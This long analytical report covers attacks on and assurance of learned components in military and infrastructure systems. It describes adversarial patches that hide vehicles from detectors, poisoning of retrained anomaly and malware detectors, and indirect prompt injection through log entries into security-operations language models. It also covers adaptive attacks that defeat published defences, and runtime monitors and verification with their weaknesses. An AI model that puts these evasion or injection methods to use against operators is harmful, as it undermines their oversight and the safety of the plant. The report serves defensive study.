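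Assuming that the attacker has the defender's own training images favours the attacker. Some other mismatches between attacker and target also matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues tested a patch designed for YOLOv3 against YOLOv11n, a far smaller detector that might run on a drone. The retrained YOLOv11n's confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55, which still counts as a detection. An army therefore gains some protection by not publishing which detector it uses. But the patch worked well when viewed from a moving drone over a crowded car park, where the original detector's confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.04.

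The 63 test images all come from one camera above one street, so they are far from 63 independent trials. The experiment also measured only the detector, whereas a surveillance system usually follows an object over many frames and may need to recognise it only once. If a detector missed a car in 90% of frames and the misses were independent, it would still have an 88% chance of detecting the car at least once in 20 frames. With the same patch in every frame the misses are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, and it cannot be calculated from the detector's score alone.

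Human approval gives little protection against this kind of failure. A person who looked at the picture would see a car with a strange pattern on its roof, but an approver reviews only what the system proposes, and the system proposes nothing when the detector misses the car. If an attack instead made the detector report a tank where there was none, the approver would have a proposal to review and could reject it.

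Researchers have since moved from patches to whole surfaces. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a method for designing clothing meant to hide its wearer from detectors on drones as the body moves and the light changes. Covering a real vehicle seems harder. Designers usually develop vehicle camouflage in simulators with few vehicle shapes and scenes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) warns that the resulting patterns may be difficult to use on physical vehicles.

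### Detectors that retrain on data an attacker can reach

Anomaly detectors in power and water systems learn a plant's normal readings and raise an alarm when new readings differ from them. Because normal operation changes over time, engineers often retrain these detectors on recent data. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an intruder who controls some of the sensors could exploit this retraining by sending false readings while the plant is collecting training data. The detector learns these readings as normal, so the intruder can later use them to conceal a real attack.

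This requires much more access than sticking a patch on a car. The intruder must already control a sensor or its connection, stay unnoticed until the model is next retrained, and know roughly what the later attack will look like in the data. CISA warns that plants may make the last requirement easier to meet when they gather operating data in one place to train AI, because an intruder who steals the data can plan a more precise attack on the process.

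If the poisoning succeeds, the alarm fails but the plant keeps running. The intruder still has to disturb the physical process, and a mechanical relief valve or hard-wired cut-off does not depend on the detector. Vassilev and colleagues give no success rate for this attack, and the real poisoning cases they list all come from online services. The attack is a good reason to protect training data, but they provide little evidence of how often it would succeed at a working plant.

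The physics of the plant also limits what an intruder can fake. Suppose a tank has a surface of 100 square metres and the flow meters show 10 cubic metres an hour more coming in than going out. The level must then rise by 10 centimetres an hour. An intruder who falsifies only the level gauge will break this relation, and a simple check that is never retrained can detect this. To pass the check, the intruder would also have to falsify the flow meters to match. Researchers found a similar limit in network security, where methods borrowed from image attacks produced traffic that could not exist because its features contradicted one another. Later methods included these constraints in the search for an attack and succeeded, so the limit makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

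Malware detectors are easier to poison because they learn from files that strangers submit. The submitter does not need to control the labels, which antivirus programs usually assign. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted backdoors in several types of model without controlling the labels, using collections of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. Two common techniques for cleaning training data did not stop the attack. In a real case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal scanning service began to misclassify that family.

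If the plant never retrains its detectors, drift will make them worse, but retraining on whatever data arrives may let an intruder influence what they learn. Retraining only on data that an independent source has confirmed reduces that risk but takes time and labour.

### Language models that process an attacker's text

A security operations centre might use a language model to summarise logs, explain alerts and recommend a response. The model receives the operator's instructions and the log entries as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore try to place instructions in the logs. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the application directly.

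The attack needs very little access, because logs record what outsiders do, including the names and addresses they supply. Almost anyone who can reach a network can therefore put some text into its logs. The attacker also needs to know little about the model, because the instructions are in ordinary language. Knowing the operator's set-up probably helps, though.

Researchers have used indirect injection to make models summarise sources wrongly, hide particular sources from the user, and stop using a search tool. In one experiment, a single crafted document in the collection a model consulted influenced its answers. Researchers have also shown how a malicious email could make an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book. These demonstrations concern chatbots, email assistants and document search, so applying them to a security operations centre is an inference. But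 the weakness is the same, and a log is more exposed to attackers than most document collections.

Security judgements by language models can also change without any hidden instruction. Ghanem cites a test in which researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Renaming parts of the code, which doesn't affect how it runs, reversed the answer in about one case in six. Adding unrelated library functions reversed it in about one in four. Newer models are much more capable, so the exact rates are surely out of date. However, an attacker would search for the most effective changes, which the researchers did not do.

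How far the damage spreads depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only writes summaries, the whole system fails when a person acts on a false one. If it can call tools, an injection may directly cause it to, for example, run the attacker's code or send out private data. At the water plant, an injected instruction might make the model describe ransomware as a scheduled backup and recommend leaving the server connected.

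An engineer who has to approve the recommendation may provide no protection, because the engineer relies mainly on the same misleading summary as the program. In the Eckhardt and Lee model, this case is hard for both the program and the engineer. The engineer can check the recommendation independently only by looking at the raw log or the server itself, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

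No current defence stops every injection. Developers mark untrusted text, filter out anything that looks like an instruction, or train models to rank their operator's instructions above text from other sources. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers of applications that handle untrusted text can assume some injections will succeed, and limit what a compromised model can do. For example, one model could read the logs without access to any tools and pass only a few fixed fields to a second model that can act. The plant's security would then depend less on whether the first model can be fooled and more on whether a false value in those fields could cause serious harm.

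### Defences and attackers who adapt

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against evasion. During training, engineers repeatedly search for changes to the inputs that fool the model, and add the altered examples to the training data with the correct labels. The model learns to resist the worst changes in the set Δ that the engineers chose. If they trained it against faint noise over a whole image, it may still fail against a bright patch in one corner. The method takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. When Wang and colleagues tried it with their few hundred images, training was unstable and the model performed badly in every setting.

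ARMOR is meant to provide a similar benefit with fewer resources. For part of the training, it blacks out everything outside the labelled cars and places random patterns on the cars, which should push the model to rely on features of the car. It defended against patches far better than the alternatives, but did worse on images with motion blur and no patch, where its detector's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the retrained detector. A moving drone might encounter motion blur every day and an adversarial patch rarely or never, so the better choice depends on how likely an attack is.

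Other defences, such as randomised smoothing, come with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change below a certain size can alter it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. In a grey image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a patch of 30 by 30 pixels that changes each pixel by 0.5 has a size of 15, so a guarantee for changes up to size 1 would not cover it. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing performed poorly even against patches with random patterns, with an average confidence of 0.46. Smoothing can also require thousands of calculations for each image, which is too slow for live video.

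Engineers can also guarantee a limit on the effect of poisoning. They divide the training data into 100 parts, train one model on each, and combine the models' outputs by majority vote. Each poisoned example falls into one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is 70 to 30, then 19 poisoned examples could reduce the majority to 51 to 49 but not reverse it. This protects against an attacker who can add only a few files, but not against a falsified gauge that reports once a minute, because its 1,440 poisoned readings a day are enough to reach all 100 parts.

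Engineers can also inspect the training data and discard examples that look unusual or that reduce accuracy when added. Inspection works best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data, and less well against a few carefully chosen examples. Checking a finished model for backdoors may be even harder, as theorists have constructed backdoors that no efficient test could find. If the plant records where each piece of data came from and signs it cryptographically, an intruder cannot change the archive without being detected. But a signature only shows that a reading came from a certain gauge, so it does not help if an intruder already controls the gauge.

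Input checks are meant to detect an attack before it reaches the model. Wang and colleagues tested a leading method that finds suspicious patches and covers them. In one example with two patched cars, the method found only one patch, and the detector still missed that car after the patch was covered. There are also theoretical grounds to expect little from such checks, because reliably detecting manipulated inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

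Many defences did very well in their first tests but failed soon afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another that defeated 13 published defences. A defence can pass a test and still be vulnerable because, in the formula for evasion, robustness depends on the worst change in Δ, while a test with a fixed attack tries only the changes that attack produces. Other changes may work even if all of these fail. Some defences made the search harder by hiding the information that attackers use to adjust each pixel, but the harmful changes still existed. Attackers found them by replacing the step that hid this information with an approximation.

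*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against a set of recent language model defences whose reported attack success rates in fixed tests had been close to zero. A low published rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the testers knew the defence and tried to break it.

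Wang and colleagues tried to break their own defence. Their first attack on the finished ARMOR model started from a patch designed for the original detector and reduced average confidence to 0.62, which is above the detection threshold. Starting from a random pattern instead reduced it to 0.48, just under the threshold, so the testers' arbitrary choice of starting pattern determined whether the average counted as a detection. ARMOR still performed much better than the other defences, but a more skilled attacker might lower the figure again.

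*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) studies adaptation in a whole system, the open-source self-driving package Autoware, run in the CARLA driving simulator. Attacking and defending agents took turns revising their methods. The attacker won if the car crashed or left the road, the defender won if it completed the route, and running out of time was a tie. In the fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers began to target the newest defence. The defenders then added several safeguards, including ways to detect a stalled car and steer back to the centre of the lane. The attackers responded with false obstacles that appeared intermittently. Some defences recovered the car, and some attacks kept working. The drives were simulated, but the study measured whether the vehicle completed its route, which matters more to an operator than its detector's score.

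### What GARD and SABER set out to measure

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two programmes on these problems. DARPA (2019) said it created the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD aimed to develop defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

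The programme's main practical result was a set of shared tools. One of them, Armory, is a virtual testbed where researchers can repeat an evaluation and alter the scenario to check whether a defence gives "repeatable results across a range of attacks" (DARPA, 2021). The others include a software library of attacks and defences, a collection of images for studying physical patches, and deliberately simple defences on which evaluators can practise. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office and planned to wind the programme down in fiscal 2024. In the same article, a DARPA official called GARD's defences state of the art, but DARPA's own summary, *GARD*, gives no figures for how well they worked.

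GARD's tests also did not closely match field conditions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes the programme's seventh evaluation, which used scenes from the CARLA simulator. The evaluators digitally inserted patches into finished images rather than rendering them as objects in the scene, so the patches were not exposed to all the conditions a printed pattern must withstand.

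The second programme, SABER, began from this gap. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that laboratory studies may mislead because they usually give the attacker the model's weights and exact control over its input. It treats their results as an upper bound on what attacks achieve in practice. That seems right for a single printed patch, but it may be wrong for an enemy who combines methods, for example by breaking into a network to steal the model before designing the patch.

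SABER plans two exercises, each with four one-week experiments over nine months. In one, the attacking team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a goal, and in the other it tries to make drones fail their missions. The team receives no passwords or model weights in advance and may use physical objects, hacking and electronic warfare. It must cause these effects through the AI, so taking over the steering directly does not count.

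DARPA will score the attackers with a single number:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the θ values are weights. The target is to raise the score 40% above the first experiment's by the ninth month. Suppose the three weights are each one third, and the first attack leaves the vehicle at 80% of its normal speed with T and C both at 0.6. The score is 1.5, and the target is 2.1. The team could reach the target by cutting T and C to about 0.31, with the vehicle still at 80% of its normal speed. The higher score would then reflect cheaper and faster attacks, which matter to an army, but no increase in damage. Anyone deciding whether to trust the vehicle would need to see P separately.

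In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests. No results from the exercises appear to be public yet. DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems are largely unknown.

### Rare in the field or rarely recognised

Critics can fairly object that laboratory attacks bear little resemblance to real ones. The best field evidence in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues comes from a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found that 100 of them, about 2%, had been altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and the researchers saw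 no sign of the mathematical searches common in the research literature. The identity service ID.me also recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

These cases support part of the objection. Attackers do try to evade learned components, but they use the simplest method that works. A plant that prepares only for optimised attacks may be defending against the wrong attacks. However, simple methods may be common because current detectors are easy to fool, and better detectors would give attackers a reason to use stronger methods.

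Defenders of the research reply that operators would seldom recognise a successful attack, because an evasion that works looks like a harmless event or, if someone discovers it later, an ordinary mistake by the model. In the phishing study, for example, the researchers searched among pages the detector was uncertain about, so their sample excluded any page that had fooled it completely.

The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence. If operators recognised one attack in 100, there would still be a 5% chance of their recognising none after about 300 attacks. But recognising none is also consistent with fewer attacks, or no attacks at all, so this calculation cannot show whether hidden attacks are taking place or how often.

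Random audits would be of limited help. If the plant's engineers checked 300 events that the detector had passed as harmless and found no attacks, they could conclude with 95% confidence that attacks made up at most 1% of such events. On a network with a million events a day, about 10,000 could still be attacks. Intrusions discovered by other means probably provide better evidence. Engineers can check how the detector scored the files and traffic involved, and whether the intruder had altered them to lower the score.

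## Mathematical proofs and runtime monitors

Even if every attack in an experiment fails, a better attack might still succeed. A mathematical proof can rule this out for all the inputs it covers, including ones no tester has thought of. Researchers can now prove some properties of neural networks with more than a hundred million weights. If a component is too complex for a useful proof, engineers can put a runtime monitor around it and prove that the two together stay within a limit.

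### Passing a range of inputs through a network

To state a property of a network f, engineers choose a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property holds if f(x) is in Y for every x in X. A single counterexample, an input in X whose output is outside Y, disproves it. X contains far too many inputs to test one at a time, so programs called verifiers calculate with ranges of inputs at once.

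Suppose the water plant uses a tiny network to set the speed of a drainage pump from the water level x, in metres. The network has two neurons, each of which does a subtraction and replaces any negative result with zero:

a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, x − 2)

speed = a − b

The pump's normal full speed is 1, and its motor overheats above 1.5. The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 at levels from 0 to 3 metres.

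For these levels, x − 1 lies between −1 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2. In the same way, b lies between 0 and 1. The speed is therefore at most 2 − 0 = 2 and at least 0 − 1 = −1. This range contains every speed the network can produce, but it is too wide to prove the limit. The calculation combined the largest a with the smallest b, although a reaches 2 only at a level of 3 metres, where b is 1. The verifier can narrow the range by splitting the region and repeating the calculation for each piece:

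| Water level | a | b | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The speed stays at or below 1.5 in every piece, so the property holds. A verifier can avoid some of this splitting by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. Above 2 metres both neurons are positive, so the speed is (x − 1) − (x − 2), which is exactly 1. The best current verifiers combine the two methods.

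The difficulty of verifying a network grows quickly with its size. If each neuron's output is either zero or positive, 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can skip most of these combinations, because within a small region of inputs many neurons can be in only one of the two states.

### ACAS Xu and the verification competitions

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. In the original work, checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

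Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. To settle a check, a tool must either prove that the network has a stated property or find an input that violates it. The tools proved 139 properties and disproved 47, about a quarter of the total. A buyer who hears that a network has been through complete verification should therefore ask what the result was.

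The 2026 competition had 24 sets of checks in its main track, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 checks. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Checks | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
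|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
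| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network, though some of those properties allowed a change to only one pixel. It had much more trouble with the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller but involve more complicated calculations. The language models that a security team might use are also transformers, but far larger. The percentages are weak evidence of how the tool would perform on typical inputs, because the designers of several sets, including the one for transformers, removed checks that were too easy.

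The power grid networks, which predict how to run a grid for a given demand, are the closest to infrastructure. The checks test whether a small change in demand could make the predicted settings break a physical constraint, such as the limit on a transmission line, by more than a tolerated amount. The designers had chosen checks that a simple attack could not break, but the verifier still found six counterexamples that an engineer relying on that attack would have missed.

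Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A late bug in one unfinished tool caused 955 of these results. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although an AI coding agent wrote it over two months.

The organisers notice a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, 77 more than the winner. ACT received full marks, but the designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the score is weak evidence that the extra proofs are valid. In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to output proofs that another program can check.

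### What a proof leaves out

Nobody can write down the set of all pictures that show a tank the way the engineers could write down the limit on the pump's speed. This is the specification bottleneck from the opening section. Researchers usually prove a narrower property of image classifiers called local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every picture that differs from one known picture by less than a small amount.

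The input changes tested are very small. In one set of checks from the competition, an indoor robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties in this set and disproved six. Because the checks let each pixel vary independently within its range, some counterexamples may be images that no real camera movement would produce.

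Networks trained to be verifiable over larger regions are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that researchers trained to be easy to verify, using small photographs in ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the test pictures, it was correct and a verifier could prove that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 of its range would not alter the answer. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even the larger change is only about 3% of the range, so these proofs, like the guarantees from randomised smoothing, would not cover a printed patch.

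The region that matters is even harder to define for malware, because attackers rewrite programs rather than make small changes to numerical inputs. Verifiers settled all the malware checks in the competition, but Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the properties being checked. Without that description, a security team can't tell which kinds of evasion the 121 proofs rule out.

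A proof about a network also takes the input as given. If an intruder makes the level gauge show half a metre while the basement floods, the pump network returns a speed of zero. This is within the proven limit, so the property holds and the pump stays off.

Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the arithmetic in a proof can differ from the machine's. The competition's organisers fixed the version of the software that checks counterexamples because a different version can turn a borderline case from valid to invalid. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

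Within its region, a proof is still much stronger than a test because it covers the worst input, which is what matters against an adversary. Proofs also help with retraining. A program that the plant retrains every month will never accumulate 30,000 decisions without a mistake, but engineers could rerun 186 two-minute checks overnight. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends using proofs together with test results in an assurance case, but warns that proofs require specialists, become expensive for large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

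### The simplex architecture

Engineers can also leave the learned component unproved and limit what it can do. The usual design is the simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Suppose a learned model at the water plant decides when to fill a storage tank, so as to use cheap electricity. The tank overflows at 5 metres. With the inlet valve open, the level rises by at most 10 centimetres a minute, and the valve takes three minutes to close. The design has four parts:

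- Untrusted controller: the learned model opens and closes the valve as it chooses.
- Monitor: a simple program reads the water level once a minute.
- Switching condition: the level is 4.6 metres or higher.
- Fallback: a hand-written rule closes the valve and keeps it closed until the level has dropped to 4 metres.

The proof takes a few lines. If the monitor reads a level just under 4.6 metres, the learned model stays in control for another minute, and the level can rise to almost 4.7 metres. The fallback then takes over, and the level rises by at most another 30 centimetres while the valve closes. It therefore stays below 5 metres whatever the learned model does.

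The proof uses the size of the tank, the speed of the valve and the largest possible inflow, but not the model's weights. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, consider this a major advantage. The proof gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complex, and it still holds when that controller changes, so engineers could retrain the model every month without repeating the proof.

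The switching condition must be met well before the system reaches its limit. At 4.9 metres with the valve open, the tank has not overflowed, but no action is certain to prevent an overflow. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which cannot stop in time. A car at speed v is safe only if its distance from the wall is at least v²/(2a), where a is its maximum deceleration. In their terms, the constraint set contains all the states that break no rule, and the safe set contains only those from which the system can always recover.

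A weak fallback therefore restricts the learned component. If the valve took ten minutes to close, the monitor would have to intervene at 3.9 metres, and the model would lose the use of another 70 centimetres of the tank. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots by giving the system several proven fallbacks and choosing among them as conditions change. In the paper's tests, the robot stayed safe under injected faults and when its main controller was a model trained to imitate another controller.

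Engineers often can't calculate an aircraft's safe set in advance because it has too many dimensions. Instead, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current position many times a second and take over when the simulated recovery would only just succeed. This requires an accurate forecast, and forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they extend.

The guarantee also depends on the monitor's inputs. If the learned model and the monitor share a level gauge, one false reading can defeat both. The Department of Defense adds that monitors make a system more complex, use computing power and need verification themselves.

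### Ground collision avoidance and the X-62A

The best-known monitor of this kind is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student was unconscious and could not have approved the recovery.

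*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by 2023. This already exceeds a projection, cited in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), that it would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. These counts include only rescues, so estimating a failure rate would also require counts of the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily. The designers tried to keep unnecessary interventions rare by having the system act only after a pilot would normally have acted.

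Auto GCAS is good evidence that a machine can safely override a person without prior approval, as long as the action is brief and simple and a mistake does little harm. It is only indirect evidence about learned components, because it contains none and it supervises a human pilot, not a learned controller.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI can fly, is a step closer. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor on it that gradually mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's instead of switching abruptly:

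command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the remaining safety margin and β is a positive constant that sets how early the monitor begins to act. With a large margin, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe set, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the fallback takes over completely. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn.

Over five flights in September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. In one test, the monitor kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both boundaries. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Their guarantee was correct for a simplified model of the aircraft, which assumed that the g-force would never overshoot the commanded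 value. Limiting the command was therefore enough in the model, but the real aircraft behaved slightly differently.

By the zero-failure formula, 14 successes would show only that the failure probability is below about 19%, even if the tests were independent. A human flew the aircraft in every test. In theory it makes no difference who flies, but an AI pilot might manoeuvre in ways that the simplified model describes less well.

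### Safety shutdown systems

Industrial plants have separated control from protection for decades. A control system runs the process, and a shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves stops it when a quantity such as pressure or temperature reaches a limit. A boiler is in a safe state once the fuel is off and the pressure is falling. A nuclear reactor is harder to make safe because it needs cooling even after shutdown, so some equipment must keep working.

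Two identical shutdown computers protect against a broken part, but not against an error in the software they share. *GURU* reports that, based on operating experience with digital control in nuclear plants, such shared faults are the main concern when several systems could fail together. The established defence is to use different designs. The experiments on separately written programs suggest that this helps, but less than it would if the programs failed independently. A shutdown rule simple enough to verify mathematically avoids part of the problem, provided the engineers chose the right limit.

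### Looking for a safe state in cyber defence

A simplex design for the water plant's security program would treat the learned program as the untrusted controller and need a fallback that is safe whenever the monitor switches to it. Neither isolating the control server nor leaving it connected meets this condition, because the right choice depends on whether the attack is real. The monitor would also have to track the state of the network, part of which an intruder is trying to hide. How far an attack can get in a minute has no physical limit comparable to the tank's maximum inflow. The Department of Defense calls defining a safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge even for autonomous vehicles, whose motion follows known physical laws.

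A more modest goal is to limit the harm that the defence itself can do. For example, the plant's operators could forbid the program from isolating both redundant control servers, or more than two office computers an hour. A monitor can enforce such rules reliably because it checks every command the program issues. If a command would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and calls an engineer. Engineers could prove that the program will never cause certain outages, but the proof would not limit what an attacker does.

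Such rules can also make the defence much less effective. The detector in the base-rate example raised about 1,000 false alarms and 10 true ones a day. A limit of two isolations an hour would reduce wrong isolations from about 1,000 a day to fewer than 48. But if the program could not tell which alarms were more likely to be correct, it would isolate an infected machine only about once every two days. An attacker who knew the limit could use it up with decoys before starting the real attack.

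The plant could instead change its equipment so that isolation does less harm. If the local controllers can run the pumps without the server for eight hours, isolating the server is a reasonable fallback for that long. The engineers would have to test the controllers this way regularly and be able to reconnect the server before the eight hours are up. Quick rollback, which some published criteria for cyber agents require, would also reduce the harm.

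*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) identifies runtime assurance as a missing layer in telecommunications networks run by AI. It describes a version of simplex in which each of several controllers has its own monitor, and warns that interactions between controllers make safety much harder to establish. At the water plant, for example, two security programs might each isolate one of the two control servers. The plant would then stop, even though each program had obeyed a rule against isolating both.

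*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which is closer to cyber defence, proposes a gate for changes that AI agents request to cloud infrastructure. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is correct remains probabilistic and depends on good calibration. That judgement therefore needs the same statistical evidence as any other learned component. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies a similar separation to advice from language models in industrial plants. The model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator runs a series of checks on it and records the first failure. The benchmark is meant for comparing models and does not claim the guarantees of a certified protection system.

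Both designs check a proposal before it takes effect, much as a human approver does. A cloud service usually keeps working as before when a change to it is rejected, but rejecting a proposal to isolate a system during an attack leaves the intruder connected.

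## Official tests and rules on human approval

Governments have written test procedures that require evidence that a learned component works, and approval rules that require a person to supervise it. An organisation can often comply with an approval rule by assigning a supervisor who never catches a mistake. Several official documents combine testing and approval requirements, but they differ a great deal in how much evidence they require and who must obey them.

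### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets procedures for operational testing, which checks whether AI-enabled equipment works for its real users in realistic conditions. It also covers live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual divides a model's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Who has access | Use |
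|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers and testers | Adjusting the model's weights, but never judging its performance in operation |
| Validation | Developers and testers | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Finding the capabilities and limits of the finished model |
| Independent test | Testers only | Judging the model in realistic and unfamiliar conditions |

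If developers could see the independent set, they might adapt the model to it, even without meaning to. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a boat detector, each of which is right 90% of the time, and tests them all on the same 100 pictures. If the versions err independently, the best one will score about 95% by luck. The developer will keep that version, but on new pictures it will be right only 90% of the time. Real versions share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller, but a developer may also try hundreds of versions, which makes it larger.

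A withheld set also gradually becomes less useful, because the developers learn a little about it from each score the testers report. The manual provides for the independent set to grow, which should slow this.

The independent test set must resemble real operations, allow for faulty inputs and include examples unlike the training data. It may consist entirely of synthetic data, which is a weakness because developers and testers might use the same simulator. Their two sets could then share the simulator's mistakes even if they had no pictures in common.

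The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no acceptable failure rate. Each programme defines its own criteria for an adequate test, depending on the risk. Suggested measures include how much the test data differ from the training data and whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in operation. For example, a set of ship pictures might include fog and darkness but no foggy nights. These measures help testers find gaps, but the zero-failure bound still depends on the number of independent trials. A buyer told only that a system has completed operational testing can't work out its failure rate.

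### Tests of the whole system and its users

Under the manual, testers may examine the model by itself, but they must examine it as part of the complete system. Tests of the model alone can show how much models trained on the same data differ. Tests of the complete system can reveal problems that appear only after installation. For example, engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and the compressed version may behave differently from the one they tested. The experiment with printed patches on cars measured the detector's confidence, but a test of the complete system would also show whether a surveillance system would lose track of the car.

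The manual requires live fire tests to include attacks on the AI, and lists data poisoning, evasion, interrogation (querying a system to learn about it) and extraction (retrieving information from it). This is an advance on tests that only measure accuracy, but the manual does not specify how skilled the attackers must be, how long they have, or whether they know the defences. These details matter because adaptive attackers have defeated language model defences that looked almost perfect in fixed tests. Two programmes could therefore both comply with the manual, even if one had much weaker evidence of security than the other.

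Testers must also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, both across its operating envelope and when it leaves that envelope, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. At the water plant, testers could describe 100 situations to the engineers, ask which ones would make the security program isolate a server, and compare their answers with what the program does. An engineer who can't predict what the program does on ordinary days is unlikely to notice when it goes wrong. But an engineer might predict every routine case correctly and still fail on the rare ones that matter. The manual sets no passing score for users either.

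Testing continues after the system enters service. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain each model and what new tests follow. Program managers need criteria for when to test further, and the test organisations must support ways to detect drift promptly and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual does not specify how much of the evidence for an old version still counts for a new one. In the calculations for self-driving cars, the answer to that question changed the result by more than 150 million miles.

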